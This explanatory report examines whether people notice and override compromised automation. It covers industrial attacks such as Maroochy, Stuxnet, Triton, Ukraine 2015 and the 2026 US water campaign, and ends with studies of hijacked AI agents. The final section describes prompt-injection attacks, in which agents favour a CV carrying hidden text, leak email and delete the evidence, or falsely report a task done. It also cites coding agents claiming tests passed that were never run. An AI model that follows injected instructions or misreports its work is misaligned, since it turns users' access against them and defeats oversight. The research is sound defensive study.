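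Whether the assistant could then stop the car depends on what the attacker controls. If the attacker has only misled the sensors, the driving software may still obey an instruction to pull over. But an attacker who controls the driving software can ignore the instruction, because it has to pass through that software. A remote stop that worked in both cases would need its own radio link and its own means of braking or cutting the power. Cars are easier to stop safely than drones because a parked car is usually safe, though not if it stops on a railway crossing.

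An attack on a whole fleet would also overwhelm a system designed for occasional requests. Suppose one assistant supports 20 cars, all 20 go wrong together, and the assistant needs 30 seconds to stop each one. Even if every command works, the last car keeps moving for ten minutes.

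## What do plant operators notice when their screens show false values?

In three well-documented attacks on industrial plants, staff noticed that equipment was misbehaving but assumed a fault was the cause. They took five to seven weeks to find the real cause at an Australian sewage system, about two months at a Saudi petrochemical plant and roughly two years at an Iranian uranium plant. The control-room screens did not show the attack in any of these cases.

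### Where the numbers on the screen come from

Control-room operators see very little of the plant directly. A sensor measures the level in a tank and sends a signal to a *programmable logic controller* (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs pumps, valves and similar equipment. The PLC uses the reading to control a pump and keeps a copy in its memory. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) points out that control-room software gets the values it displays from this memory, not from the equipment itself. If the PLC stops updating its memory, a tank can overflow while the screen still shows it half full.

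Alarms usually depend on the same readings that appear on the operator's screen. A high-level alarm compares the tank reading with a limit, so a false reading can keep the alarm silent even if nobody has tampered with the alarm itself. An operator who doubts the number and checks the trend graph, the alarm list and a second screen may be relying on the same false value each time.

The operator needs an independent channel, one that does not pass through the compromised controller, such as a mechanical gauge on the tank, a laboratory sample or a colleague who goes to look. Without one, the operator has no cue, which is the first link of the override chain, until the process produces a symptom that people can see, hear or smell.

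### Seven weeks of faults at Maroochy

In early 2000, the council of Maroochy Shire, a district in Queensland, Australia, had just installed a radio system to run its 142 sewage pumping stations. A small computer at each station controlled the pumps and sent alarms to a central computer. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that pumps were not running when they should have been, alarms were not reaching the central computer, and the computer kept losing contact with stations. Staff could see when they had lost contact, but a missing alarm was harder to notice because a station whose alarm an attacker has suppressed looks the same as one with no alarm to send.

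The system was new, and Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the council's water and sewage systems, later said it was easier at first to blame installation errors. The contractor, Hunter Watertech, reinstalled the software and checked the system, but pump settings kept changing in ways the system could not have caused automatically.

The system had no log of the commands sent over the radio network, so the contractor added one in early February. The contractor's investigator, Mr Yager, found that the messages corrupting the system seemed to come from pumping station 14. He went there and found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed the station's identification number to 3, so any further message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March, during another malfunction, he exchanged messages with the false station.

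From the log alone, he would have traced the messages to a healthy station, because the attacker had given a false address. The visit and the new number showed that somebody else was sending them. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the first faults to late January, about seven weeks before this confirmation. The criminal case dates the offences from 9 February, five weeks before the confirmation.

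The attacker was Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation for Hunter Watertech until he resigned in December 1999. The council had since refused to hire him. Staff had not yet identified him on 16 March. On 26 March a pumping station overflowed, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped. Police arrested Boden on 23 April.

Attempts to repair the damage made the evidence harder to interpret. At his trial, Boden pointed out that the log contained messages identical to those he was accused of sending, but from other addresses. Two engineers testified that people trying to fix the system had sent those messages. Before late January, the system had recorded at most three or four faults a day. The daily count did not return to normal until October, months after the arrest, because the attack had left so many problems.

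Idaho National Laboratory suggests that staff might have noticed earlier that equipment was missing or that Boden's car was near their sites. This is easy to say in hindsight, but a check of the contractor's stores would not have depended on the compromised radio system.

### Broken centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet, the malicious program that altered operators' readings, damaged gas centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. These cylinders spin at supersonic speed to enrich uranium, and Iran's were an old design that often broke. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* quotes officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, as saying that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail each year. In a plant with 5,000 centrifuges, that would be about ten failures a week.

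The control-room display showed running centrifuges as green dots and centrifuges isolated by the plant's protection system as grey dots. Grey dots were so ordinary that two appear in official press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008. Operators could see that centrifuges were failing, but the display gave them no reason to suspect sabotage.

The false view differed between versions of Stuxnet. The earlier version, which raised the gas pressure, repeatedly replayed 21 seconds of normal readings to the control room. The later version, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, did not replay anything, although Langner says most accounts assume it did. Centrifuge speed is normally constant, and the controller stopped updating its speed reading during the attack, so any display would have kept showing the usual number.

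Staff on the plant floor had a better chance of noticing the later attack. In one stage, the centrifuges slowed almost to a stop and then sped up again. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard this if they had taken off their protective headsets, but he does not report that anyone heard it.

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) gives the fullest account of what staff concluded, though it comes from unnamed officials who mostly saw events from the attackers' side. These officials said the Iranians were mystified when centrifuges began to fail in 2008, partly because no two attacks were exactly alike. The attackers expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence, and the plant reportedly fired people.

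According to reports that circulated within the IAEA, the Iranians eventually distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. This gave the control room an independent but limited source of information. An observer can report a strange noise or a wrecked machine but cannot see the pressure inside a pipe.

Suspicion of sabotage also took working centrifuges out of service, because staff would shut down a whole group of 164 to investigate when a few failed. Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* reports that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 984 between June and November 2009, which is exactly six groups of 164. These shutdowns may help explain the drop, which looks more like technicians taking whole groups out of service than 984 separate breakdowns. It is also uncertain whether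 Stuxnet caused the problems because, as Langner notes, outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected.

A year before Stuxnet was identified, an engineer at Neda, an Iranian contractor it had infected, came close to finding it. In July 2009 he wrote on an internet forum that all his company's PCs had the same software error. He suspected a virus that spread on USB flash drives, as Stuxnet did, but the discussion ended without a solution. He and his colleagues had scanned the machines and found nothing because no antivirus company yet recognised Stuxnet, even though somebody had submitted an early sample to a shared scanning service in 2007.

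In January 2010, IAEA inspectors saw centrifuges failing at an unprecedented rate, and the technicians replacing them were apparently bewildered. Five months later, a Belarusian security company, which had not been asked about centrifuges, found the malicious files while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting. If the 2008 failures were the first, finding the files took about two years, and analysts then needed more time to work out their purpose.

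### Two shutdowns at a Saudi petrochemical plant

Many hazardous plants have a *safety system*, a separate set of controllers that shuts the process down when pressure, temperature or another quantity leaves its safe range. It is supposed to work even when the ordinary control system is wrong, so it should be an independent channel. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to reprogram the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

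In August, staff saw the plant shut itself down with no dangerous condition to explain it. FireEye, a security company investigating the incident, reported in December that some of the safety controllers had detected a mismatch in their own programs and moved the plant to a safe state. FireEye thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while trying to develop a way to cause physical damage. The owner called in investigators, who traced the attack to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

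There had been an earlier shutdown in June. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, said publicly in 2019 that the controllers' manufacturer, Schneider Electric, had examined the equipment after that shutdown and blamed a mechanical fault. A US indictment made public in 2022 also describes two emergency shutdowns, so the June shutdown is well established, but the evidence for the mistaken diagnosis comes mainly from responders' accounts.

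If those accounts are right, the attackers had about two more months in the plant because the first shutdown looked like a fault. When a safety system shuts down a plant without a visible hazard, a faulty part is a natural explanation. The shutdown also left the plant in a safe state, which may have made the investigation seem less urgent.

The case is weak evidence that staff can detect this sort of attack, because they had a cue only when the attackers made a mistake. If an attacker successfully disables a safety system, every reading on the screen may be correct, but operators wrongly believe that the plant will shut itself down in an emergency. Everything may look normal until an emergency occurs.

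### Altered displays and silent alarms in 2026

US agencies have reported similar tampering this year. In April, the FBI, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) warned in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that attackers had altered data on operators' displays at American organisations, including some in water and energy. EPA (2026), the environmental regulator that oversees water utilities, added that organisations had reported tampering with sensors through software.

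An update on 22 July reported a more serious見 finding, that the attackers had changed controller programs in ways that disabled important shutdown and alarm functions, "allowing systems to enter unsafe conditions without notifying operators of the anomalies". In one case, the altered program kept the controller's ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Equipment could therefore have appeared to work normally after losing its protection.

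The reports mix confirmed tampering with warnings about its consequences.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Attackers altered data on operators' displays | Reported as fact in April and July |
| Attackers disabled shutdown and alarm functions | Reported as fact in July, without naming plants |
| Attackers overrode instructions that kept a process safe | Reported as fact at one unnamed US victim |
| A process became unsafe and operators did not know | Described as something the changes allowed, with no specific incident |
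| Operators could miss dangerous levels of chemicals in water | A warning in the press |

Other descriptions of the July findings differ in certainty. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)*, written for water utilities, says that a successful attack "could" have these effects. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) quotes Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos as saying, "Operators see normal displays. No alerts fire." He was explaining how such an attack works and named no plant where it had happened. The agencies do not describe what any operator saw or how long anyone took to notice, so these cases cannot yet be compared with Maroochy or Natanz.

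FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), published on 30 July, mentions an organisation that found altered controller files after noticing that the programs differed across several of its sites. Comparing the programs themselves could reveal tampering even if every display looked normal. Comparing sites would not help if an attacker had made the same change at all of them, so a trusted copy kept offline is a better reference. FBI, CISA and NSA recommend comparing the running program with one known to be good, and checking that a backup is clean before restoring it.

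They also recommend turning the physical switch found on some controllers to the "run" position, which prevents remote changes to the program. Staff should check the program first, because the switch will also lock in any malicious changes already made. According to Schneider Electric, someone at the Saudi plant had left the switch on the safety controllers in the position that allowed changes. An operator can check the position of such a switch by looking at it, even when the screens show false values.

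At most of the water utilities attacked in late July, the attackers locked staff out of their controllers, much as Ukrainian operators lost their consoles in 2015. Staff can hardly miss a lockout, but they may not look for an altered alarm function until the alarm fails to sound.

### Why a fault was the first explanation

Staff in all three earlier cases had good reasons to suspect a fault first. Faults are common and attacks are rare, so one strange symptom should not change an operator's mind by much. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much it should:

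odds of attack after a symptom = odds before × (chance of the symptom in an attack ÷ chance of the symptom in a fault)

As an invented example, suppose that one in 1,000 episodes of trouble at a plant is an attack, and that each of several symptoms is ten times as likely in an attack as in a fault. After one symptom, the chance of an attack is only about 1%. If the symptoms are independent, it is about 9% after two and 50% after three. Readings from the same compromised controller are not independent, so three of them, whether normal or strange, should count as only one piece of evidence.

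A failed repair can be one of the more informative symptoms. Reinstalling the software at Maroochy should have fixed an installation error, so a fault became a much less likely explanation when the settings kept changing. A second unexplained shutdown at the Saudi plant similarly made a fault less likely. The evidence was weaker at Natanz because centrifuges there normally failed often, so a new one could also break for ordinary reasons.

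Operators can check for an attack before it becomes the most likely explanation. If the chance of an attack is 9%, reading a gauge by hand or comparing a controller's program with an offline copy is often worthwhile, even though shutting down a cascade of 164 centrifuges may not be. Plants could require such a check whenever a repair that should have worked does not. Maintenance staff could then check without accusing anyone of sabotage or even believing that an attack was likely.

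The right check depends on the attack. A local gauge could expose a false pressure reading but not a disabled alarm, since the pressure may be normal at the time, so testing the alarm would be better. A laboratory sample could reveal a wrong chemical dose in drinking water, though perhaps only after some of the water had left the plant. In the three older cases, the decisive evidence came from a radio log and a site visit, from files on crashing computers, and from an examination of the safety controllers and their workstation, rather than from a gauge or a sample. Outside specialists or a contractor found it each time, not the operators in the control room.

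These cases do not show how often operators would catch a false reading under controlled conditions. The flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues is only partly comparable, because people who missed a fault behind the green "OK" light could have found it by checking the gauge. An operator whose screen shows false values may check every gauge on it carefully and still find nothing wrong.

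The record probably also makes attacks look easier to discover than they are, because it contains only those that somebody eventually recognised. If an attacker damaged a pump once and never returned, staff would replace the pump and record a mechanical failure.

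## Can plant operators win back control once they see the attack?

Operators have usually regained control by going to the equipment, and seldom from the screen where they saw the attack. In Ukraine in 2015, control-room staff watched intruders cut the power and could not stop them, but crews restored power within hours by closing breakers by hand. When attackers locked American water utilities out of their controllers in July 2026, most of the utilities that described their response kept the water flowing through *manual operation*, which means running equipment by hand or by local switches, without the automated control system. Manual operation requires available staff, equipment they can operate on site, and enough time to act before customers' supply runs out.

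### Three power companies lose their consoles

Power distributors deliver electricity to homes through substations, which contain *circuit breakers*, switches that cut the current when they open. At three distributors in western and central Ukraine, operators could open and close many of these breakers from a control room. On 23 December 2015, attackers used the companies' own control software to open them.

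The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC, 2016). E-ISAC, a US information-sharing centre for electricity companies, produced the report with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) adds several details about the day of the attack. The two accounts give only a few exact times, and the last two rows below are based on the reported lengths of the blackouts.

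| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:30 p.m. | Lights go out in parts of Ivano-Frankivsk, a regional capital. Another part of the grid fails a minute later |
| About 3:35 p.m. | Kyivoblenergo, which serves the region around Kyiv, begins to lose 30 substations |
| By about 4 p.m. | The attackers have struck all three companies |
| 6 p.m. | One control centre loses its backup power |
| About 6:35 p.m. | Kyivoblenergo has its substations back |
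| By about 9:30 p.m. | Most places have power again |

Operators saw cursors move across their screens as the intruders switched off one substation after another. The attackers changed the passwords, so the operators could not log back in. Unlike the operators at Natanz, who saw false values, they had a mostly accurate picture of what was happening and could hardly have mistaken the attack for a fault. The last step of the override chain failed because their commands no longer worked.

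Regaining control of the consoles would not have helped the operators much either, because the attackers had also disabled the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations. They also wiped computers that staff needed for the repair. When the backup power failed at 6 p.m., the operators at that control centre lost their view of the network as well.

The attackers also flooded the call centre of at least one company with thousands of calls. Calls from real customers would have given operators an independent source of information about who had lost power. E-ISAC at first suspected that the attackers wanted to keep that information from the operators, but later thought they more likely wanted to frustrate customers. Either way, Prykarpattyaoblenergo, the company in Ivano-Frankivsk, had to ask its customers not to report outages.

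The best-known record of the attack is a phone video of a cursor moving by itself while Ukrainian staff look on. The computer in the video was a test machine that was not connected to grid equipment. The attackers took over working consoles by similar means, so the video gives a fair idea of what operators saw, but it doesn't show anyone trying to save a substation.

E-ISAC suggested two measures that might have given the operators a better chance. The first was to limit each workstation to one part of the network, so that an intruder at the console for the eastern breakers could not open the western ones. The second was a quick way to stop the system from accepting commands from suspect computers. Using it would cut off the operators' own remote control, which is a serious loss during a false alarm but a small one when an intruder already has the console. They would also have to decide quickly,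 because the first two areas lost power a minute apart. Sobczak and Behr report that at least three other Ukrainian energy companies stopped the same campaign before it caused physical damage, but they do not describe how.

### Closing the breakers by hand

The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers manually. This worked because the attackers had opened the breakers but had not damaged them, and because crews at the substations could close them without the control-room computers or the devices that relay those computers' commands. A company whose breakers had no local controls, or that no longer employed enough people to visit them, would have had to repair its computers first.

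The blackout affected about 225,000 customers and lasted less than six hours in most places. Early counts of the affected substations probably understate the work of restoring power. E-ISAC counted "at least 27" across the three companies but suspected the true number was higher, which it must be if Kyivoblenergo alone lost 30. Idaho National Laboratory later put the total at more than 50.

The operators at the consoles did not prevent the blackout and barely slowed it, but the crews in the field kept it from lasting days. Whether this counts as a successful human defence depends on what the people were supposed to prevent. Circumstances also helped, because the weather was unusually mild for December, hospitals had backup generators, and many customers were used to power cuts.

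The power came back the same evening, but secure remote control took far longer to restore. The companies spent months in what Sobczak and Behr call "manual mode" because they could not trust their networks enough to return to normal. Grid operators still face this kind of damage. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that in December 2025, attackers damaged remote control units in Poland's energy sector and caused a loss of view and control between power facilities and the distribution grid.

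### Did an operator in Oldsmar catch an intruder?

A well-known incident in Oldsmar, Florida, a city of about 15,000 people, seems to show an operator regaining control from his screen. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the city's water plant reportedly saw his cursor moving by itself as someone raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Water plants add a little lye to make water less acidic, but a large dose is dangerous. The operator immediately put the setting back.

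Three days later, Bob Gualtieri, the county sheriff, announced the incident and described it as an intrusion through remote-access software. He said the operator had also noticed someone using the computer remotely on the morning of the incident but thought nothing of it, because his supervisor often did so. Gualtieri said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the change.

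The Oldsmar story is now much less certain. In 2023, Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. There may still have been an intruder, since investigators may have lacked the records to identify one, but Oldsmar is no longer good evidence that operators catch attackers.

Even if Gualtieri was right, the operator had advantages the Ukrainians lacked. He could see the change being made, his mouse still worked, and he had a day or more to correct the setting. If Braithwaite was right, someone promptly corrected a bad setting, which has little to do with hijacking. Either way, the case doesn't show whether an operator can regain control once his password has stopped working.

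### The water campaign of July 2026

Many American operators were in that position on 27 July 2026. The attackers reached PLCs that utilities had connected to the internet, often through cellular modems so that staff could check distant pumps remotely. CISA (2026) reported that the attackers changed passwords to lock out operators and changed network addresses so that the PLCs dropped off the network. The attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The FBI and EPA also received reports of flooding and of lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

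CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers had targeted in July, in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). More than 30 of the affected utilities were in Minnesota. These figures count attacks, so many of the utilities may never have lost service. Minnesota's IT agency counted a system as "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in it (Stengle and Tucker, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, 2026). CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, although one shut down a Minnesota town's water plant.

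Five utilities have given at least an outline of what happened.

| Utility | What failed | What staff did | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Controls for the well and treatment plant | Isolated the system and restarted the plant | Asked to use less water for a few hours |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Contact with 14 sewage pumping stations and two water towers | Disconnected the equipment and ran it by hand | None reported |
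| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Some automated controls | Ran the system by hand | None reported |
| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Some automated controls | Used contingency procedures | None reported |
| Clayton County, Georgia | A pumping station | Restored pressure in about three hours | Low pressure or no water, then a boil-water notice |

In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, an operator noticed on Monday morning that the water tower needed filling but the well was not working. The mayor, Nate George, told MPR News that there was power "but there was no controls." At about 9:30 a.m., the city announced that the plant was offline "for an unknown reason", and a few hours later it blamed a cyberattack, according to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). Staff could ask residents to save water without knowing the cause, but they needed to know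 it before reconnecting the plant to the internet, where it could have gone down again.

Staff at the Braham plant isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. Both accounts may be true, since workers can run a pump by hand while someone reloads a controller. The plant may also have been off for longer than either source reports. The attacks on Plymouth and Clayton County came at around midnight or one in the morning, and if Braham's came then too, nobody noticed it for hours.

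Plymouth, with about 80,000 residents, had a larger system to run and less time to act. At 12:30 a.m., 14 of its lift stations, which pump sewage uphill, went offline. Two water towers stopped sending pressure readings. Michael Thompson, the city's director of public works, told CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that staff disconnected the systems from the internet and "just went to a full manual operation". He said sewage could have backed up into basements if nobody had pumped it. City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reports that crews re-established communications on Tuesday afternoon. They had therefore run the affected equipment by hand for about a day and a half.

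Clayton County, near Atlanta, fared worse. Williams (2026) reports in *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* that a pumping station failed around 1 a.m. and that some customers had little or no water. Crews restored pressure by about 4 a.m., and the utility lifted its boil-water notice the next day after tests showed the water was safe. The utility says only that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to" the failure.

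In Clayton County and Braham, how much time the staff had seems to have mattered more than how fast they worked. Clayton County's crews restored pressure in about three hours, in the middle of the night. Braham's plant was off for at least an hour and a half in the daytime, and possibly much longer, so its staff were not clearly faster. But customers in Braham barely noticed, because its tower usually holds enough water for two days.

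These five utilities are not a fair sample. WNOV (2026) reports that only four of the roughly 30 affected Minnesota systems have become public, and the state classifies the rest as nonpublic. A utility that coped well has more reason to describe its response than one that flooded a pumping station. None of the five accounts includes the flooding that the FBI mentions.

### Why the same attack did more damage in some places

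The FBI and EPA say the harm to a utility depended on several factors, including the model of the controller, whether it ran equipment or only monitored it, and the utility's ability to switch to manual operation. If a controller only reports the water level in a tower, staff who lose it can drive to the tower and look. If it runs the pump, the water stops until someone starts the pump another way.

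The agencies do not say how much each factor contributed, so the good outcomes can't be credited to manual operation alone. The attack on Plymouth mainly cut communications, which is easier to work around than a failed pump. Maple Plain and South St. Paul have not said which controls they lost.

Maple Plain offers an unusual comparison because its water system had lost pressure about two weeks before the attack, with no attacker involved. On 11 July, the radio link between the city's water tower and its treatment plant failed. Somebody had disabled the alarms that should have reported the failure, and the city had to issue a precautionary boil-water notice, according to City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026). During the attack on 27 July, staff knew early in the morning that something was wrong, monitored the system around the clock and kept the water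 supply running throughout. City of Maple Plain's *Cyber Security Incident-Update 07-29-26* (2026) records that the local emergency ended after two days.

The radio failure, an ordinary fault that nobody noticed, therefore did more harm than the attack, which someone did notice. The attack may have been milder, though, and the city had begun making corrections after the first incident, so its staff may have been unusually well prepared for the second. In both cases, the remedy was for a person to know that the automatic system had stopped and take over its work.

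A working alarm also let operators take over in an earlier attack. In 2023, hackers linked to Iran shut down a device that regulated water pressure at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Fortune (2024) reports that an alarm alerted the crew, who quickly switched to manual operation, and that customers were unaffected. If the attackers had also silenced the alarm, the crew might not have known about the shutdown until customers reported a problem.

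### Four days offline in Britain

In August 2026, the *Sunday Telegraph* reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The government has confirmed less than the headlines suggest. The energy department called it "an incident impacting a small-scale energy generator" and said it never put the wider energy system at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that Michael Shanks, the energy minister, called the generator "tiny" and wrote that nobody had lost power.

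Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials had confirmed a four-day shutdown of a UK power plant and linked it to Iran, but the statement it quotes mentions neither the four days nor Iran. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) attributes both details to the *Telegraph*. The National Cyber Security Centre, which handles attacks on British infrastructure, had reportedly received no outage reports from regulated power-station operators. This is consistent with the plant being too small to be required to report an outage.

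None of these accounts describes what the staff saw or did, so outsiders can't tell whether they lost control for four days or chose to keep the generator off while they checked it. Keeping it off would have been sensible, because a stopped generator is normally in a safe state and other power stations can cover for such a small one. A four-day outage would be a serious failure at a water plant with two days of storage, but here the staff may simply have been cautious.

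### What it takes to run a plant by hand

Stored water gives staff time, and a simple calculation shows how much:

time until the tank is empty = water stored ÷ (rate of use − rate of refilling)

When the pump is off, nothing refills the water tower. If the tower holds two days' supply and residents cut their use by a quarter, the water lasts about 2.7 days (2 ÷ 0.75), which gives the crew an extra 16 hours. Braham's request to save water was useful even though the tower did not run low, because nobody knew at 9:30 a.m. how long the repair would take. In a sewage system, the time available depends instead on how much empty space is left in the pipes. A local power network stores almost no energy, so the Ukrainian customers lost power as soon as the breakers opened.

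Staff are the next constraint. In an invented example, a crew needs half an hour for each lift station, including the drive, and the sewers can hold four hours' flow. One crew would take seven hours to visit 14 stations, so the last ones would overflow before it arrived. Two crews could finish in three and a half hours, but they would have only half an hour to spare and would need to start another round immediately.

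Running a plant by hand for a long time requires far more people than reacting to a brief failure. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Braham has two people in its public works department. They were still running the plant by hand a week after the attack, and George said that nobody could change the treatment without being inside the plant, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). They could probably manage because a town with a full water tower doesn't need its pump to run all night. Two people could not run a larger plant by hand if it had to treat water continuously.

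Utilities connected their controllers to the internet so that a very small staff could look after equipment spread across a town. A utility that cut its staff because it had remote access may no longer have enough people to operate without it. Some operators have chosen not to use remote access. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had purposely kept such technology out of his system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

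The equipment must have controls that work without the compromised computer, such as a hand switch on a pump or a wheel on a valve. A hand switch wired through that computer would be of no use, and a crew may not discover the problem until they need the switch. The breakers in the Ukrainian substations had controls that worked independently. ASIS International reports that Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, has called for federal money to help water utilities replace ageing controls and operate safely when digital systems fail, including through manual controls and physical safety mechanisms.

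Practice is the easiest requirement to neglect, and manual skills fade without it, as Bainbridge warned. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation and to test backups and standby equipment routinely. South St. Paul and Maple Plain both credited contingency procedures they already had, but neither has said how often staff rehearsed them. Dosing a town's water by hand involves more than the three written steps that were enough for Lanigan's drivers.

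Utilities have kept manual operation going for anywhere from hours to months. The water plant in Minot, North Dakota, ran by hand for about 16 hours after a ransomware attack in March 2026, according to a report reposted on longform.social. Plymouth managed a day and a half, Braham at least a week, and the Ukrainian distributors months, though according to E-ISAC the distributors were still running their networks under constraints after restoring power. Staff who are doing the automation's work by hand have less time for a burst pipe or a storm, and tired people make mistakes that the automation would not have made.

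## Do people notice when an AI agent working for them has been hijacked?

In experiments, people usually don't notice when an AI agent working for them has been hijacked. In the largest experiment, with 303 people, users who had no strong warning noticed something odd in about one in twelve of the tasks that a hijacked agent did for them. Someone who asks an agent to answer email or book a trip often has only the agent's own account of what it did, while a water-plant operator whose screen goes dark can drive to the pump and look at it.

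### How an agent can turn against its user

In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This happens because the boundary between instructions and data is blurred, as *BrowseSafe++* (2026) notes. The agent then uses the access its user has given it, such as logged-in accounts and stored passwords, against that user's interests. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes this danger for agents that browse the web.

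The user may get no sign that the agent has been hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that tested whether agents could be hijacked this way. In one scenario, a shopping assistant posts a one-star review instead of the five-star review its user asked for, then falsely tells the user that the five-star review is up.

Agents that have not been hijacked also leave most of their actions out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 ordinary sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Reports are supposed to be short, but some also made unsupported claims, such as "All tests pass" after a session in which the agent had not run any tests. A user who reads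 only the report is unlikely to notice one harmful action among 59.

### Nine tasks with a hijacked agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured what users notice by building HAT-Lab, a set of simulated workplaces with a working email program, realistic CVs and a complete code library. They recruited 303 people online, most of them under 35, and 87% used AI language models frequently or every day. Each person did three of nine tasks with an agent's help, believing the aim was simply to get the work done.

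The agent was compromised in every task. When helping to choose a job applicant, it favoured the one whose CV contained hidden text. It reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed. It added ten dollars to one taxi firm's fare so that a rival looked cheaper. In the email task, it sent private information to an outsider and then deleted the evidence.

For each task, participants answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. To identify it, a participant also had to correctly describe how it worked. Among participants who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified one.

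The first figure is more relevant to stopping the agent, since a user who merely thinks the output looks wrong can still throw it away. The second matters afterwards, because a user who takes a strange result for an ordinary mistake may correct it and give the same agent the next job. Neither figure counts overrides, because the researchers asked only what people had noticed.

Li and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of participants, but their tables add up only if they are shares of tasks. With 183 people doing three tasks each, 8.6% is 47 of 549 tasks, and 2.7% is about 15. The rate is higher when counted by person. Across all the warning conditions, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

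Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants said they were confident they could spot problems in an AI system's output. Comparing that with the 2.7% figure for explaining an attack exaggerates their overconfidence, because they were asked about errors of any kind. A fairer test is to compare participants by confidence. The confident ones did no better, noticing something in 8.0% of tasks compared with 8.9% for the less confident. People who said they often double-checked AI output also did no better than those who said they rarely did.

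Some of the failures had little to do with users' attention. A user can check a depression score by adding up the patient's answers, but an email that the agent has sent and deleted leaves almost nothing to find, so the cue in the override chain may never have reached the user. The study also had no tasks with an uncompromised agent, so it can't show how many of the people who answered "unsure" would have said the same without an attack.

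HAT-Lab's agents ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and newer models resist some of the older attacks. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a standard injection attack failed against every model tested, although other planted instructions still worked. This resistance affects how often an agent is hijacked more than what its user notices. Newer agents also do longer jobs with less supervision, which may leave the user with even less evidence of a hijacking.

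### Which warnings worked, and whether expertise helped

Li and colleagues gave each participant one of three warnings. The weakest was a single notice at the start, and only 24% of the people who got it remembered seeing it. The second was a small icon and reminder beside every reply. The strongest was an alert that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the work until the user acknowledged it.

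| Warning | Tasks in which people noticed something | IT experts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Either of the stronger warnings more than doubled the rate. The gap between the reminder and the alert is too small to show that interrupting people works better, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The alert helped people explain what was wrong. With it, they identified the attack in 17.2% of tasks, but they noticed nothing in three tasks out of four.

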